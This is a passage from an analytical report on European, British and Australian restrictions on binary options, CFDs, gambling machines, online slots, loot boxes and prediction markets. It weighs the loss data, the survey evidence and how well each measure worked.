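A ban would cost firms their revenue from retail clients, and the minority of clients who made a profit would lose that too. One firm, CMC Markets, estimated that it would spend about £16,000 on updating its computer systems. ESMA also had to consider the efficiency of financial markets. It expected no discernible effect on prices, because the business was small and many firms did not hedge in institutional options markets anyway. It estimated that retail clients in the EU traded at most €12.5 billion of binary options a year, compared with more than €10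 trillion outstanding in those markets.

ESMA chose not to extend its ban on binary options from retail clients to professional investors "at this stage", although it acknowledged that the product's features would justify doing so. It argued that it had no evidence that professionals used binary options at all, and that they were less likely to buy one without understanding it. The national regulators had studied only retail clients.

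### The exemption for hedged options

When ESMA first renewed the ban in September 2018, it exempted binary options that lasted at least 90 days, came with a prospectus approved by a regulator, and were fully hedged, so that the seller earned only its disclosed fees whether or not the option paid out. ESMA's example was the inline warrant, which pays a fixed amount if a price stays within a set range and otherwise costs the investor the whole stake.

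ESMA gave a reason for each condition. A 90-day term leaves less room for rapid, repeated trading and gives investors time to form a view of the market. A prospectus guarantees a minimum of information. Hedging greatly reduces the conflict of interest, because the seller no longer has a reason to misreport prices or bet against its client. ESMA required all three, and it had already refused to exempt options merely because they traded on an exchange. It also worried that a firm might set the limits of the range so close to the current price that customers would treat a 90-day contract as a short-term bet, and promised to watch for this.

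These options still paid all or nothing, and ESMA considered them about as complex as other binary options. They were no better as a hedge, and fees presumably left buyers with a negative expected return. ESMA exempted them because the seller did not gain from the customer's loss and the long term discouraged repeated trading. Regulators in countries where firms sold such options had also reported no cases of significant harm. ESMA therefore did not treat a negative expected return and the lack of an obvious use as enough to justify a ban.

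Britain's FCA disagreed and included hedged options in its permanent ban in 2019. It accepted that their longer duration might reduce compulsive gambling and that firms would be less likely to market them aggressively. But they were priced like fixed-odds bets, were unlikely to be profitable over time and were of little use for managing risk. The FCA considered these reasons sufficient even without the conflict of interest. It also feared that an exemption would give firms a way around the ban.

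Germany's BaFin and France's AMF both objected during the FCA's consultation. BaFin said it did not have enough evidence of harm in its own market to justify banning hedged options. The AMF had received few complaints, which it took as a sign that customers understood the product. It called product intervention a last resort and urged the FCA to exhaust its ordinary powers first, for example by enforcing the rules on appropriateness checks.

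Both sides could find support in the law. Article 42 of MiFIR requires a regulator to consider better enforcement, which comes close to the French view, although MiFIR uses the words "last resort" only for a different power, over positions in commodity derivatives. Article 42 also allows a regulator to ban a product as a precaution before anyone has sold it. Britain was roughly in this situation, since the FCA believed that no British firm sold hedged options and no British retail client traded them. The FCA could therefore be strict with almost no disruption to existing business, whereas Germany and France had existing markets to consider.

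Neither side had good evidence about losses. The small number of complaints may mean that customers were doing well, or that they lost money slowly and blamed themselves. ESMA's decision gives no loss rate for hedged options, although loss rates had been central to the case against ordinary options. A sample of German or French accounts would have shown whether most buyers lost money.

### Why CFDs survived

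ESMA found that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money on CFDs. For binary options the figures from most countries ran from 81% to 87%, so a loss rate of 85% would not reveal which of the two products a client had bought. Many CFD firms also took the other side of their clients' trades. ESMA nevertheless restricted CFDs and did not ban them. DLA Piper (2018), a law firm, listed its five measures, and an ESMA document published by the Italian regulator Consob gives the details:

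- Firms had to limit borrowed exposure to 30 times the client's own money for major currency pairs, 20 times for other currency pairs, gold and major stock indices, 10 times for other commodities and indices, 5 times for individual shares and 2 times for cryptocurrencies.
- Firms had to start closing a client's positions when the money in the account fell to half of the minimum deposit required to open them.
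- Clients could not lose more than the money in their account.
- Firms could not offer bonuses and similar incentives to trade.
- Firms had to display a standard risk warning that included the percentage of their own retail accounts that lost money.

With €1,000 and a limit of 30 to 1, a client can hold a €30,000 position in a major currency pair. If the price moves about 1.7% against them, they lose €500 and the firm has to start closing the position. At 5 to 1, the limit for individual shares, the position is €5,000 and the same thing happens after a 10% move. Prices sometimes jump too fast for a firm to act. A sudden 5% move against the €30,000 position costs €1,500, and without the third measure the client would owe the firm €500.

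The limits also reduce losses from trading costs, because firms charge these on the whole position. If a trade costs 0.05% of the position, a client with leverage of 200 to 1 pays 10% of their own money on each trade, compared with 1.5% at 30 to 1.

Borrowing did much of the harm in CFDs, so regulators could restrict it and leave a usable product behind. A CFD's payment rises and falls with the price of the underlying asset, so investors who fear a fall in their shares can use one to offset it. In a binary option, the harm comes from the price of the bet itself. ESMA could have ordered firms to offer fairer odds, but it had argued that firms could not survive unless their customers lost money on average.

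Better information can be a suitable remedy for one product and not another. The AFM rejected it for binary options because it would leave the odds unchanged. For CFDs, information was one part of a package that also changed the product. DLA Piper expected the warning with the published loss percentage to make the industry more transparent and make investors hesitate.

### When binary options were bets

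Until 3 January 2018, Britain treated binary options as bets, and firms based there needed a license from the Gambling Commission. On that date the contracts became financial instruments and the FCA took over their regulation, though their odds stayed the same. ESMA asked for evidence on a possible ban 15 days later, and its ban took effect within six months.

The main change was in what the seller owed the customer. British gambling law aims to keep crime out of gambling, keep it fair and open, and protect children and vulnerable people. A bet that loses money on average can meet these aims as long as the operator is honest about the odds. A slot machine with an 85% return to player is legal, even though its expected return of minus 15% is worse than that of ESMA's example of a binary option. Financial firms, by contrast, have to act in their clients' best interests and design products that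 meet clients' needs, and a contract that most clients will lose money on is very hard to defend by that standard.

The move also affected what counted as a benefit. Gambling law assumes that people gamble for enjoyment, so a player who loses £20 in an evening may have received something for the money. The authorities judged binary options as investments and looked for a return, a hedge or some other economic use. This made it much easier to defend the premise that the product had no offsetting benefit.

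The AFM worried that people whose first investment was a binary option would conclude that all financial products were like it and lose confidence in the financial system, a concern that would make little sense for a casino. It also noted that customers might still find similar products in the gambling sector where gambling law allowed them. The Dutch ban thus left open whether people should be able to make such bets at all.

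It is hard to tell whether the new duty alone led to the British ban, because MiFIR's intervention powers became available on the same day that binary options changed regulator. Regulators elsewhere in Europe had treated binary options as financial instruments for years without stopping the losses.

Classification still matters for prediction markets. *ESMA “Reminds” Firms of Binary Options Obligations as Prediction Markets Flourish* (Lambert, 2026) reported that these markets were booming during the 2026 World Cup. According to Finance Magnates' *What's In a Name?*, ESMA considers an event contract a financial instrument only if its question concerns something that EU investment law covers. A yes-or-no contract on a stock index could therefore fall under the ban, while one on a football match with the same price and payout might fall under gambling law.

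## What evidence led to limits on gambling machines and online slots?

British law allows games that lose players money on average, so a negative expected return could not justify a limit on slot machines, although it was central to the case against binary options. Many players also enjoy gambling. In the Gambling Commission's survey for 2025, 69% gave fun as a reason for gambling, and 78% described their feelings about it as positive or neutral.

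Regulators had to base the case for limits on who lost the money and who was harmed. If the revenue came evenly from people spending a few pounds a week, there would be little case for limits. If most of it came from a small group, many of whom were in trouble, a limit could prevent a lot of harm without affecting most players. When the UK government began a review of gambling law in December 2020, it asked for evidence on how online losses were distributed among players.

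### Who supplies the revenue

The fullest evidence comes from *Patterns of Play* (Forrest and McHale, 2022), which analyzed records from July 2018 to June 2019 for 139,152 online accounts at seven British operators. Each operator listed every British account that had gambled during the year, and the researchers drew 20,000 from each list, oversampling frequent gamblers. They weighted the results to represent all 10.23 million accounts.

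This makes the data better than the loss rates that binary options firms compiled for their own regulators. But the data cover accounts rather than people, and they leave out what someone lost with operators other than the seven. Those seven firms took 85.5% of Britain's online betting revenue but only 37.5% of its online gaming revenue. Betting here means wagers on outside events such as football matches, while gaming means slots, casino games and bingo, where the game itself produces the result.

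Some gamblers win, which makes it difficult to measure how concentrated operators' revenue is. Over the year, 23.0% of betting accounts and 16.0% of gaming accounts finished ahead. If one customer loses £100, another loses £50 and a third wins £60, the operator keeps £90, and the first customer's loss equals 111% of its revenue. To avoid results like this, the researchers ranked accounts by total stakes and measured each group's share of operators' revenue.

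| Accounts, ranked by amount staked | Share of all revenue | Share of betting revenue | Share of gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% |

These shares appear in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024), a *Journal of Gambling Studies* paper that uses the same records. Across all gambling, the top 10% of customers supplied 79.0% of revenue and the bottom half about 0.5%.

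Many businesses depend on their highest-spending customers. The paper cites a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers accounted for 67% of sales on average. Spending on online gambling is concentrated in the same way, but to a greater degree.

The percentages in the table are similar for betting and gaming, but the sums behind them are much larger in gaming. Customers had to stake about £30,000 a year to be in the top 1% in betting and about £117,000 in gaming. Operators kept 8.7% of betting stakes and 4.2% of gaming stakes, so at average margins those thresholds imply losses of roughly £2,700 and £4,900 a year. The betting figure is probably too high, because heavy bettors tend to lose a smaller share of their stakes than average. On slots, which brought in most of the gaming revenue, the top 1% of players lost an average of £10,491 each. The median British household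 had a disposable income of £29,400 a year.

The concentration of spending can therefore mislead if considered without the amounts spent. Forrest and McHale give the example of a product on which 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week. Spending is equal, but the product would still worry any regulator.

Gaming also drew more heavily on poorer areas. The most deprived fifth of neighborhoods supplied 29.2% of players and 25.2% of revenue, compared with 12.9% and 15.0% from the least deprived fifth. These figures are only limited evidence that poorer people lost more, because the records contain no incomes, and the big losers in a poor neighborhood may be its richer residents.

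### Why heavy spending does not prove harm

Forrest and McHale did not have the account holders' incomes or PGSI scores, so they could not tell which heavy spenders were being harmed. They cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of people who gambled beyond low-risk limits suffered harm.

A Finnish study, summarized in the review *Gambling consumption and harm*, found that heavy spenders and problem gamblers overlapped only partly. The 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all gambling spending, and 29% of them were problem gamblers. This group included 46% of all problem gamblers, so a limit that affected only the heaviest spenders would have missed more than half of problem gamblers.

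Researchers get around this by linking spending to another record, most simply a survey of the account holders. NatCen's *Patterns of Play* summary describes a follow-on survey of some of the account holders in the sample. Those who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to be problem gamblers in 2020–21. People who said they had found it difficult to manage financially were about twice as likely as those living comfortably to have spent more than £700 with the operator (25% against 12%). The survey reached only a subsample, and the pandemic began between the spending and the PGSI answers.

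Other researchers ask about spending and symptoms in the same questionnaire. Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, surveyed members of an online panel who had bet on sports at least monthly before the pandemic. In the second wave, which covered August to October 2020, 14.1% of the 2,980 gamblers scored 3 or more on the PGSI, and that group made 43.5% of the spending. The threshold of 3 includes people at moderate risk as well as problem gamblers. The group's share varied greatly by product:

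- It made 15.0% of the spending on lotteries.
- It made 53.0% of the spending on online slots.
- It made 89.8% of the spending on online casino games.

The 43.5% figure is uncertain. For the three months before the pandemic, the same survey produced a figure of 28.5%, from an almost identical share of gamblers (13.1%). A few people can change the total substantially, since the largest single answers for online casino games and online horse betting were £100,000 or more. Most people also seem to have reported what they staked, not what they lost. Bettors' memories are poor too: when researchers compared 514 Australian bettors' recollections of the previous 30 days with their accounts, only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

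The direction of the finding still holds. In both waves, people with elevated scores spent more than their share, slightly more on lotteries and far more on online casino games. Operators could produce much better estimates from their own records. Wardle and colleagues report that the Gambling Commission had asked companies to estimate how much of their revenue came from people with gambling problems, but the answers are confidential.

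Bank records show gambling alongside the rest of a person's finances. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, a 2021 paper by Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group covering up to 6.5 million customers. In a sample of about 102,000 customers, 43% made at least one electronic gambling payment in 2018. The median gambler spent £125 over the year and the mean was £1,345, which again suggests that the heaviest spenders accounted for much of the total.

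The researchers then compared the share of people's spending that went on gambling with their finances a month later, controlling for age, gender and income. A rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a 51.5% higher rate of payday loans, from 0.97% of people to 1.47%, and a 97.5% higher rate of missed mortgage payments. They also followed a larger group for more than five years and found higher mortality among the heaviest gamblers. Among 44-year-old women, the estimated chance of dying within five years was 50 in 10,000 for those who did not gamble and 69 in 10,000 for those who spent 30% of their total spending on gambling.

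The paper states that none of this shows gambling caused the harm. Someone may gamble because they lost a job, and depression might lead to both gambling and debt. Measuring the outcome a month later helps only a little, because people's gambling habits persist.

Bank records have other gaps. In *Scaling Up the Evidence*, Murphy and Muggleton (2025) argue that open banking, in which customers agree to share their records from any bank, catches people who spread their gambling over several operators and could be built into randomized trials. But it misses cash, which some people with a gambling disorder use to hide their gambling. One dataset of more than a million people covered only those who had applied for a credit rating.

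### How many people have a gambling problem?

Estimates of the number of people harmed by gambling differ by a factor of almost three. In the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, which the Gambling Commission launched to replace older surveys, 2.7% of adults scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) in 2024, up from 2.5% in 2023 (Clarke, 2025, *Half of British adults gambled in last month*). The National Health Service's survey for England, which also uses the PGSI, put the figure at about 1% in 2024 (SBC News, 2026). Britain has about 1.4 million problem gamblers if the first estimate is right, or about half a million if the second is right and holds for the whole country.

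The difference must come mostly from who answers and how openly they do so. The Commission writes to households and asks people to respond online. Gamblers may be more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about gambling, which would raise the estimate. Patrick Sturgis, the London School of Economics professor who independently reviewed the survey, warned that it risked substantially overstating gambling harm (Guernsey Press, 2024). The health survey covers many other topics, so it is less likely to attract gamblers in particular.

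Critics of the Commission's figures have had some official support. In November 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the Commission had met six of its nine recommendations but needed to explain the survey's bias more clearly (Tupikova, 2026, *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias*). Two weeks later the Commission published an estimate that 49% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, and said in the release that the survey may overestimate this figure (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission GSGB*).

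The argument for the new survey is that older ones missed people with gambling problems. Telephone surveys had put problem gambling as low as 0.3%, which was probably an underestimate even at the time, according to AOL's *Harm from problem gambling in Great Britain*. Someone who hides gambling from their family may well hide it from an interviewer. Older surveys also found very few cases. The 2010 national survey questioned 7,756 people and based its estimate of 0.7% to 0.9% on fewer than 100 of them, according to Muggleton and colleagues. *New GSGB data*, from the campaigning charity Gambling with Lives, treats the Commission's figure as the best estimate available.

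The Gambling Commission also stresses that it now has three years of comparable results, and it calls the 2025 rate of 2.4% stable. Comparable results are a good reason to use the survey to track changes, since a bias that stays the same each year does not hide a trend, but they don't show that the rate itself is accurate.

The estimates of 1% and 2.7% probably err in opposite directions, so the true figure plausibly lies between them. A survey of emotional dependence on chatbots would have the same problem, because its result would depend partly on who agrees to answer.

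The dispute matters less for limits on particular products. In its first year, the Commission's survey found that the rate of problem gambling among people who had played online slots was more than six times the average. Even if the survey attracted too many heavy gamblers, only an unusual bias would produce a gap that large. But the gap may be partly due to people who already have a gambling problem choosing slots.

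### The £2 limit on betting-shop machines

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touchscreen machines in betting shops, best known for roulette. A player could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. At roulette's house edge, a player lost an average of £2.70 on each £100 spin, or £486 in an hour at full speed. With a £2 maximum stake, the average loss over the same hour is less than £10.

The government consulted on a lower limit in October 2017 and announced the £2 maximum in May 2018. It took effect in April 2019. The decision came before the *Patterns of Play* account data, which covered only online gambling.

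The government cited several findings to explain its choice. Machine players had higher rates of problem gambling than people who took part in most other forms of gambling, and many people seeking treatment named the machines as their main problem. Shops with the machines were concentrated in deprived areas. Industry records showed many sessions in which a player lost more than £1,000, and such losses were rare on low-stake machines.

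Wardle and colleagues describe an earlier estimate that problem gamblers accounted for 20% to 30% of spending on products such as these terminals and dog racing, compared with 1% to 2% for the National Lottery. They also mention industry records showing that one person spent more than £13,000 on a terminal in a single session. Forrest and McHale cite an analysis of betting-shop machines that found people playing late at night were more likely to stake the maximum.

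This evidence strongly supported lowering the £100 maximum stake but gave much less guidance on what the new limit should be. The Gambling Commission had advised a maximum of £30 or less for roulette-type games and £2 for slots games on the same machines. The government chose £2 for both because it believed a higher limit would still allow damaging losses. That worry was reasonable, since an hour of roulette at full speed would have cost £146 on average at £30 a spin. But choosing £2 over £30 was a precaution, because nobody had run a trial comparing the two limits and the government could not know how many players would move to another product.

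The bookmakers' trade body, the Association of British Bookmakers, responded with an estimate by the consultants KPMG that more than 4,000 shops would close and 21,000 people would lose their jobs. Losses on that scale would be serious. By citing the estimate, the association also conceded how much the shops depended on the machines, and on stakes above £2 in particular.

The industry also argued that the national rate of problem gambling had hardly changed since the machines arrived. That was a weak defense because the national surveys found so few cases. When an estimate for the whole country rests on fewer than 100 cases, harm to the users of one machine could grow a good deal without noticeably changing that estimate.

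### The limits on online slots

Online slots had no legal maximum stake, and some customers were staking more than £50 a spin. The government's April 2023 policy paper, *High Stakes*, proposed a limit between £2 and £15. After a consultation, the government set the limit at £5 for adults aged 25 and over, from April 2025, and £2 for those aged 18 to 24, from May 2025.

The government had better evidence this time. Account data showed large losses and long sessions on slots, and the rules were inconsistent because slot machines in casinos already had a £5 limit. A £5 maximum would also leave most people unaffected. *Patterns of Play* found that the median stake across online gaming was £1.14 for men and £0.68 for women.

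The lower limit for young adults is harder to support with the revenue figures. People under 25 held 18.9% of gaming accounts but supplied 6.4% of revenue. Those under 21 lost about £82 a year on average, compared with £658 for people aged 55 to 64. The government instead argued that young adults were more vulnerable because they had higher rates of problem gambling, their brains were still developing, and many were managing their own money for the first time. A loss of £82 may also matter more to a student than a larger loss does to a 60-year-old. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they don't show that a £2 limit protects young people better than a £5 limit would.

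A limit on stakes also misses people who lose money slowly. Players in the most deprived tenth of areas staked about £1.01 a spin or game on average, compared with £3.38 in the least deprived tenth. Players in the poorer areas made up some of the difference by playing more. Someone who stakes £1 a spin, at the 4.2% average margin and 24 spins a minute, would lose £3,000 in about 50 hours. Neither limit would affect a player who lost that much over a year by playing an hour a week.

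Operators had begun to change before the law did. Forrest and McHale describe Gambling Commission figures showing that the share of slot players staking more than £50 a spin had nearly halved at some firms. One large operator said its share of income from high spenders had dropped from 19% to 5% in three years, but it did not say how it defined high spenders. The industry could therefore argue that a legal limit was less necessary than it seemed.

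The industry's more general objection to strict limits was that they restrict people who gamble safely and send heavy spenders to unlicensed websites. The concern is legitimate, but the industry also had a lot of money at stake. Forrest and McHale concluded that effective limits on how much people could stake or lose, even if set unexpectedly high, would make the businesses unviable at their current size. A limit per spin is much less restrictive than those limits. Tupikova (2026) reported in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26, the year the per-spin limits took effect.

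### Game speed, autoplay and financial checks

The hourly cost of playing a slot depends on its speed as much as its stake. At £5 a spin, 24 spins a minute and a 4.2% margin, a player loses about £300 an hour on average. Online slots can legally run no faster than 24 spins a minute, because the Gambling Commission has required at least 2.5 seconds between spins since October 2021. It also banned autoplay, which runs successive spins without the player pressing anything, and effects that celebrate a payout smaller than the stake as a win. In January 2025 it extended the autoplay ban to other online casino games and required each round of those games to last at least five seconds.

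*Patterns of Play* supports the rule on speed, although it was published after the rule. Only 1.5% of slot players had a whole session faster than 30 spins a minute, and 23.9% of those players lost more than £2,000 on gaming over the year, compared with 3.2% of all gaming accounts. The researchers had to estimate the length of short sessions, so they may have misclassified some players. Keen gamblers may also choose to play fast, in which case slowing the game would reduce their losses by less than the comparison suggests.

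Operators had long used milder measures, but these reached few of the people losing the most. In the year covered by *Patterns of Play*, 21.5% of account holders set a limit on their own deposits. Operators contacted 3.9% out of concern about their gambling, usually by email, and telephoned 0.13%. About 3.1% of accounts lost more than £2,000, roughly 24 for every account that received a call. Gambling usually dropped sharply after a call, but nobody has established that the call caused the drop. Between 2017 and March 2023, British operators paid £188 million in penalties, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts.

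Financial risk checks are meant to find customers who cannot afford their losses. The 2023 policy paper proposed a detailed check on anyone who lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. Other countries have set fixed limits. Finland's state operator capped losses on online slots at €2,000 a month, and Germany capped deposits for online sports betting at €1,000 a month across all operators.

The British checks could affect many more people than the records of single operators suggest. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, its researchers studied bank records from more than 243,000 British gamblers. Nearly a quarter would have crossed the new loss thresholds, and they accounted for about 92% of the spending. They included vulnerable people as well as people who spread their spending over many other things, so an operator could not tell from the thresholds alone whom to stop.

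## Did the bans and limits work?

The bans ended legal sales of binary options to ordinary customers, and Australia's limits on borrowing at first cut the recorded losses on CFDs by about 90%. The results for gambling are less clear. The main difficulty in every case is telling whether someone who disappears from a licensed firm's records has stopped losing money or is losing it elsewhere.

### Binary options

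Australia's ban took effect on 3 May 2021. When ASIC extended the ban until 2031, it described it as "fully effective" in preventing retail clients from losing money on binary options in Australia. ASIC was comparing this with the A$14 million that clients of five licensed issuers had lost in the 13 months before the ban, so its claim means only that licensed firms stopped selling. Customers who moved to unlicensed websites would not appear in those records.

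ESMA reviewed the European ban within its first three months by surveying national regulators, 20 of which replied. These regulators had found few breaches, and no new firm had received permission to sell binary options since ESMA announced the ban in March 2018. But firms and customers were already finding alternatives. Slightly more customers asked to be classified as professionals in July 2018 than a year earlier, although the number was small compared with the former retail market. Firms outside the EU were approaching EU customers, which is illegal unless the customer contacts the firm first. Some firms had started selling other speculative products.

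ESMA (2020) told the European Commission that there was generally no authorized retail market for binary options left in the EU. Neither review measured what former customers went on to lose, and there is no later figure to compare with the average losses of several hundred euros that regulators reported before the ban.

The unlicensed market in binary options existed before the ban. While authorized firms could still sell the product, the FCA published a list of 94 unauthorized firms that it understood to be offering it to British consumers. It believed that most of the British addresses these firms gave were false. Their customers had no access to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, so anyone the ban pushed toward them was probably worse off.

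The ban could still have done a lot of good. If a quarter of customers had moved to unlicensed sites and lost twice as much there, total losses would have halved. For the ban to have increased total losses, most customers would have had to move, or the minority who did would have had to lose many times more than before. The regulators' reports don't suggest that either happened, but the regulators did not collect the figures needed to rule out either possibility.

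### CFDs in Australia

Australia's CFD limits took effect on 29 March 2021 and closely match Europe's. Before then, a client with A$1,000 could typically borrow enough to hold an A$500,000 position in a major currency pair. The new maximum was 30 times the deposit, or A$30,000.

ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021) uses records collected from 59 firms, covering the year before the limits and the first three months after. All figures below are for retail accounts, per quarter.

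| | Average in the year before | First quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Total lost by losing accounts | A$756 million | A$177 million |
| Total gained by winning accounts | A$385 million | A$155 million |
| Accounts that lost money | 64% | 50% |

Over the first six months of the limits, clients' net losses (losses minus gains) averaged A$33 million a quarter, down 91% from A$372 million before. ASIC (2022) announced these results when it extended the limits for five years. The share of active accounts in which firms had to close positions because the client's money was running out also fell, from more than one in four a quarter to fewer than one in 20.

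The net loss is the small difference between what losing accounts lose and what winning accounts gain, both large sums, so it can change a lot from quarter to quarter. In the last three months of 2020, with no limits in force, retail clients lost a net A$88 million, about a seventh of their loss in the spring of that year. The total lost by losing accounts is steadier. It was at least A$590 million in each of the four quarters before the limits, so the fall to A$177 million is hard to attribute to a calm market.

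ASIC also compared retail clients with wholesale clients, meaning professional and wealthy investors, who were exempt from the limits. About 63% of wholesale accounts lost money in the first quarter after the limits took effect, much the same as before, while the retail rate dropped. ASIC then subtracted the change among wholesale clients from the change among retail clients, a method called difference-in-differences. It concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the limits had reduced both the share of accounts that lost money and the number of forced closures.

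The two groups in that comparison did not stay separate, which weakens it. Active wholesale accounts rose from 1,357 in the second quarter of 2020 to 12,328 a year later, and ASIC's surveillance suggested that most of the new ones were retail accounts that firms had reclassified. If these accounts belonged to the biggest traders, reclassifying them would have lowered retail losses even if the traders lost just as much. Firms also redirected bonuses and rebates to wholesale clients once they could no longer offer them to retail clients.

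Other clients left Australian supervision. ASIC asked ten firms about their foreign clients and found that six had moved about 50,000 of them to subsidiaries abroad between the end of February and the end of April 2021. Most of those subsidiaries were in countries without similar limits. The Australian figures no longer included these clients' losses, even if the losses had not fallen.

### Three years later

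Newer figures show a smaller drop in losses under the limits than the early ones did. In the year to June 2024, according to ASIC's *Risky business* (2026), 133,674 retail clients lost a total of A$458 million and 57,183 made a total of A$172 million, both after fees. The net loss was A$286 million, or about A$71 million a quarter, which is roughly twice the quarterly loss in the first six months under the limits and a fifth of the quarterly loss before them.

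The number of active retail clients had fallen almost as far, from about 512,000 a quarter to about 110,000. Dividing the net loss by the number of active clients gives the average result per person:

- In the year before the limits, the average client lost about A$730 a quarter.
- In the first quarter after them, the average client lost about A$60.
- In 2023–24, the average client lost about A$650 including fees, or A$420 without them.

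The comparison is rough because firms may have treated fees differently in the two sets of records, and because the clients changed as many foreign customers left. But the loss per client in 2023–24 was much closer to the old level than the early results suggest. Most of the lasting fall in total losses came from a drop in customer numbers. ASIC attributes that drop partly to the limits, and also to the loss of foreign clients and the high rate at which new clients quit. Two-thirds of those who placed their first trade between July and September 2023 had stopped trading by the end of the financial year.

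The share of clients who lose money over a year has barely changed. It was 68% for all retail clients in 2023–24, compared with the 63% for currency CFDs and 72% for other CFDs that firms reported in 2017. The drop to 50% in the first quarter after the limits now looks partly due to the short measurement period, which also made binary options look better than they were. In Europe, ESMA reported fewer accounts, less trading, lower client costs and fewer forced closures after its own limits, but the share of profitable accounts stayed broadly the same.

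Limits on borrowing make each bet smaller but have much less effect on the odds of losing. In ASIC's 2023–24 records, 64% of clients with up to five open positions a month lost money after fees, compared with 76% of those with more than 50. This suggests that the chance of losing also depends on how much people trade.

The largest losses are now among clients the limits don't cover. In 2023–24, 8,402 wholesale clients lost A$738 million, an average of about A$88,000 each, compared with about A$3,400 for a losing retail client. Some of these wholesale clients are presumably rich and knew what they were doing. Others may be former retail clients who gave up their protection to keep borrowing more, and ASIC has begun reviewing how firms classify clients. Retail and wholesale clients together lost a net A$805 million or so that year. Retail clients alone had lost about A$1.5 billion in the year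 before the limits, so total losses fell by closer to half than to nine-tenths.

ASIC also found that some firms had been giving "margin discounts" to retail clients who held opposite bets on the same asset, which let those clients build larger positions than the rules allowed. After ASIC intervened, 28 firms refunded more than A$36 million.

The limits cost firms less to adopt than expected. Before making the order, ASIC used confidential estimates from eight firms and expected adoption to cost about A$20 million. Firms later reported spending A$4.7 million.

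### Betting-shop machines and Norway's slot machines

The industry had forecast that Britain's £2 limit on betting-shop machines would close more than 4,000 shops. Soon after the limit took effect in April 2019, William Hill, one of the largest chains, announced plans to close about 700. The Gambling Commission counted about 8,300 betting shops in March 2019 and about 7,700 a year later. The number has since dropped below 6,000, but that period includes the pandemic and a long move toward betting by phone. Shops closed more slowly than forecast, and nobody can say exactly how many closures the limit caused.

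Revenue from the machines fell by more than a third in the first year, so people lost less on them. The fall was smaller than the cut in the maximum stake because many players had already been staking small amounts, and others moved to the £2 slots games on the same machines. It is harder to tell how many moved to online casinos, whose revenue was growing before the cut and kept growing after it. Researchers can't work that out from industry totals and would have to follow the same players from the shop to the website.

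Norway provides better evidence because a researcher followed the same people over time. The government removed every slot machine from the country's shops, cafés and petrol stations in July 2007. Lund (2009), in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned*, surveyed about 1,300 adult machine players shortly before the removal and again some months after it. In the second survey, they were gambling less often and less overall, and had fewer gambling problems. The drop in total gambling suggests that they did not fully replace the machines with other games.

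The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have had other causes. Some of the players with the worst problems would have improved anyway, since people with extreme problems tend to have less extreme ones when measured again. In 2007 hardly anyone had a casino on their phone, so players who lost access to the machines in local shops had no close substitute on hand. A similar ban today would probably shift more gambling elsewhere. Norway later brought back machines run by its state monopoly, which required a player card and limited each person's losses.

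### Online slots in Britain

Online casino revenue, or what players lose to licensed sites, rose 14.8% in 2025–26, the first year of Britain's online slot limits.

The increase in revenue does not prove that the limits failed, because the total covers all online casino games, not only slots, and revenue might have grown faster without the limits. The increase was still predictable. Most players had been staking far less than £5 a spin, so the limit could not affect most play, and nothing prevented people from playing for longer. The national rate of problem gambling did not clearly change.

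The figures weaken the industry's warning that limits would drive players to unlicensed sites. Some heavy spenders may have left, but licensed revenue would probably not have grown so quickly if many had.

The age rule would allow a much better test. A player's maximum stake rises from £2 to £5 on their 25th birthday, and people aged 24 and 25 are otherwise very similar. Researchers with access to operators' player records could compare losses and playing time just before and just after that birthday. The same method could be used for any limit with a sharp threshold, as long as operators had to share their records.

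### Belgium's loot boxes

Loot boxes are rewards in video games that players pay for without knowing what they will get. In April 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator concluded that they were gambling under existing law, so any company selling them without a license risked prosecution. Ordinary video games could not get a license, so this was in practice a ban.

Some large companies complied. Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency that Belgian players used to buy random player packs in its football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country. But legal researcher Leon Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from paid random rewards. An earlier count by Xiao and others found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 in Britain, which had no ban. The counts come from different years, so the difference between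 them means little, but neither suggests that the ban reduced what Belgian players could buy.

Belgium's law covered loot boxes, and the regulator had said so publicly, but the law was not enforced against hundreds of companies, many of them abroad. Binary options regulators had an easier task because they were dealing with licensed firms, which they could identify and stop from trading. An unenforced ban may also do harm, because companies that obey it lose sales to those that do not, and parents may assume that games sold in Belgium have no loot boxes.

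### Prediction markets

Prediction markets have brought back the binary option's payoff under a different business model. The exchange usually earns a fee from traders who bet against each other, instead of betting against them itself.

The largest exchanges have grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, people had bet $133 million on November's US midterm elections, compared with $92.4 million over the whole 2024 congressional cycle, Reuters (2026) reported, using figures from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group. The group forecast a total of up to $1.6 billion if betting accelerated as it had in 2024. Most of the trading takes place on Kalshi, which the US government has licensed, and Polymarket, which serves its global customers from offshore.

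The legal status of prediction markets depends on the country and often on the question being bet on. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, oversees Kalshi. It tried to stop Kalshi's election contracts but dropped its court appeal in 2025 under new leadership. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), rules that the CFTC proposed in June 2026 leave elections out of the definition of gaming, so the agency's ban on certain gaming contracts would not cover election contracts. States have resisted; New York was suing to shut Kalshi down in October 2026, according to The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026).

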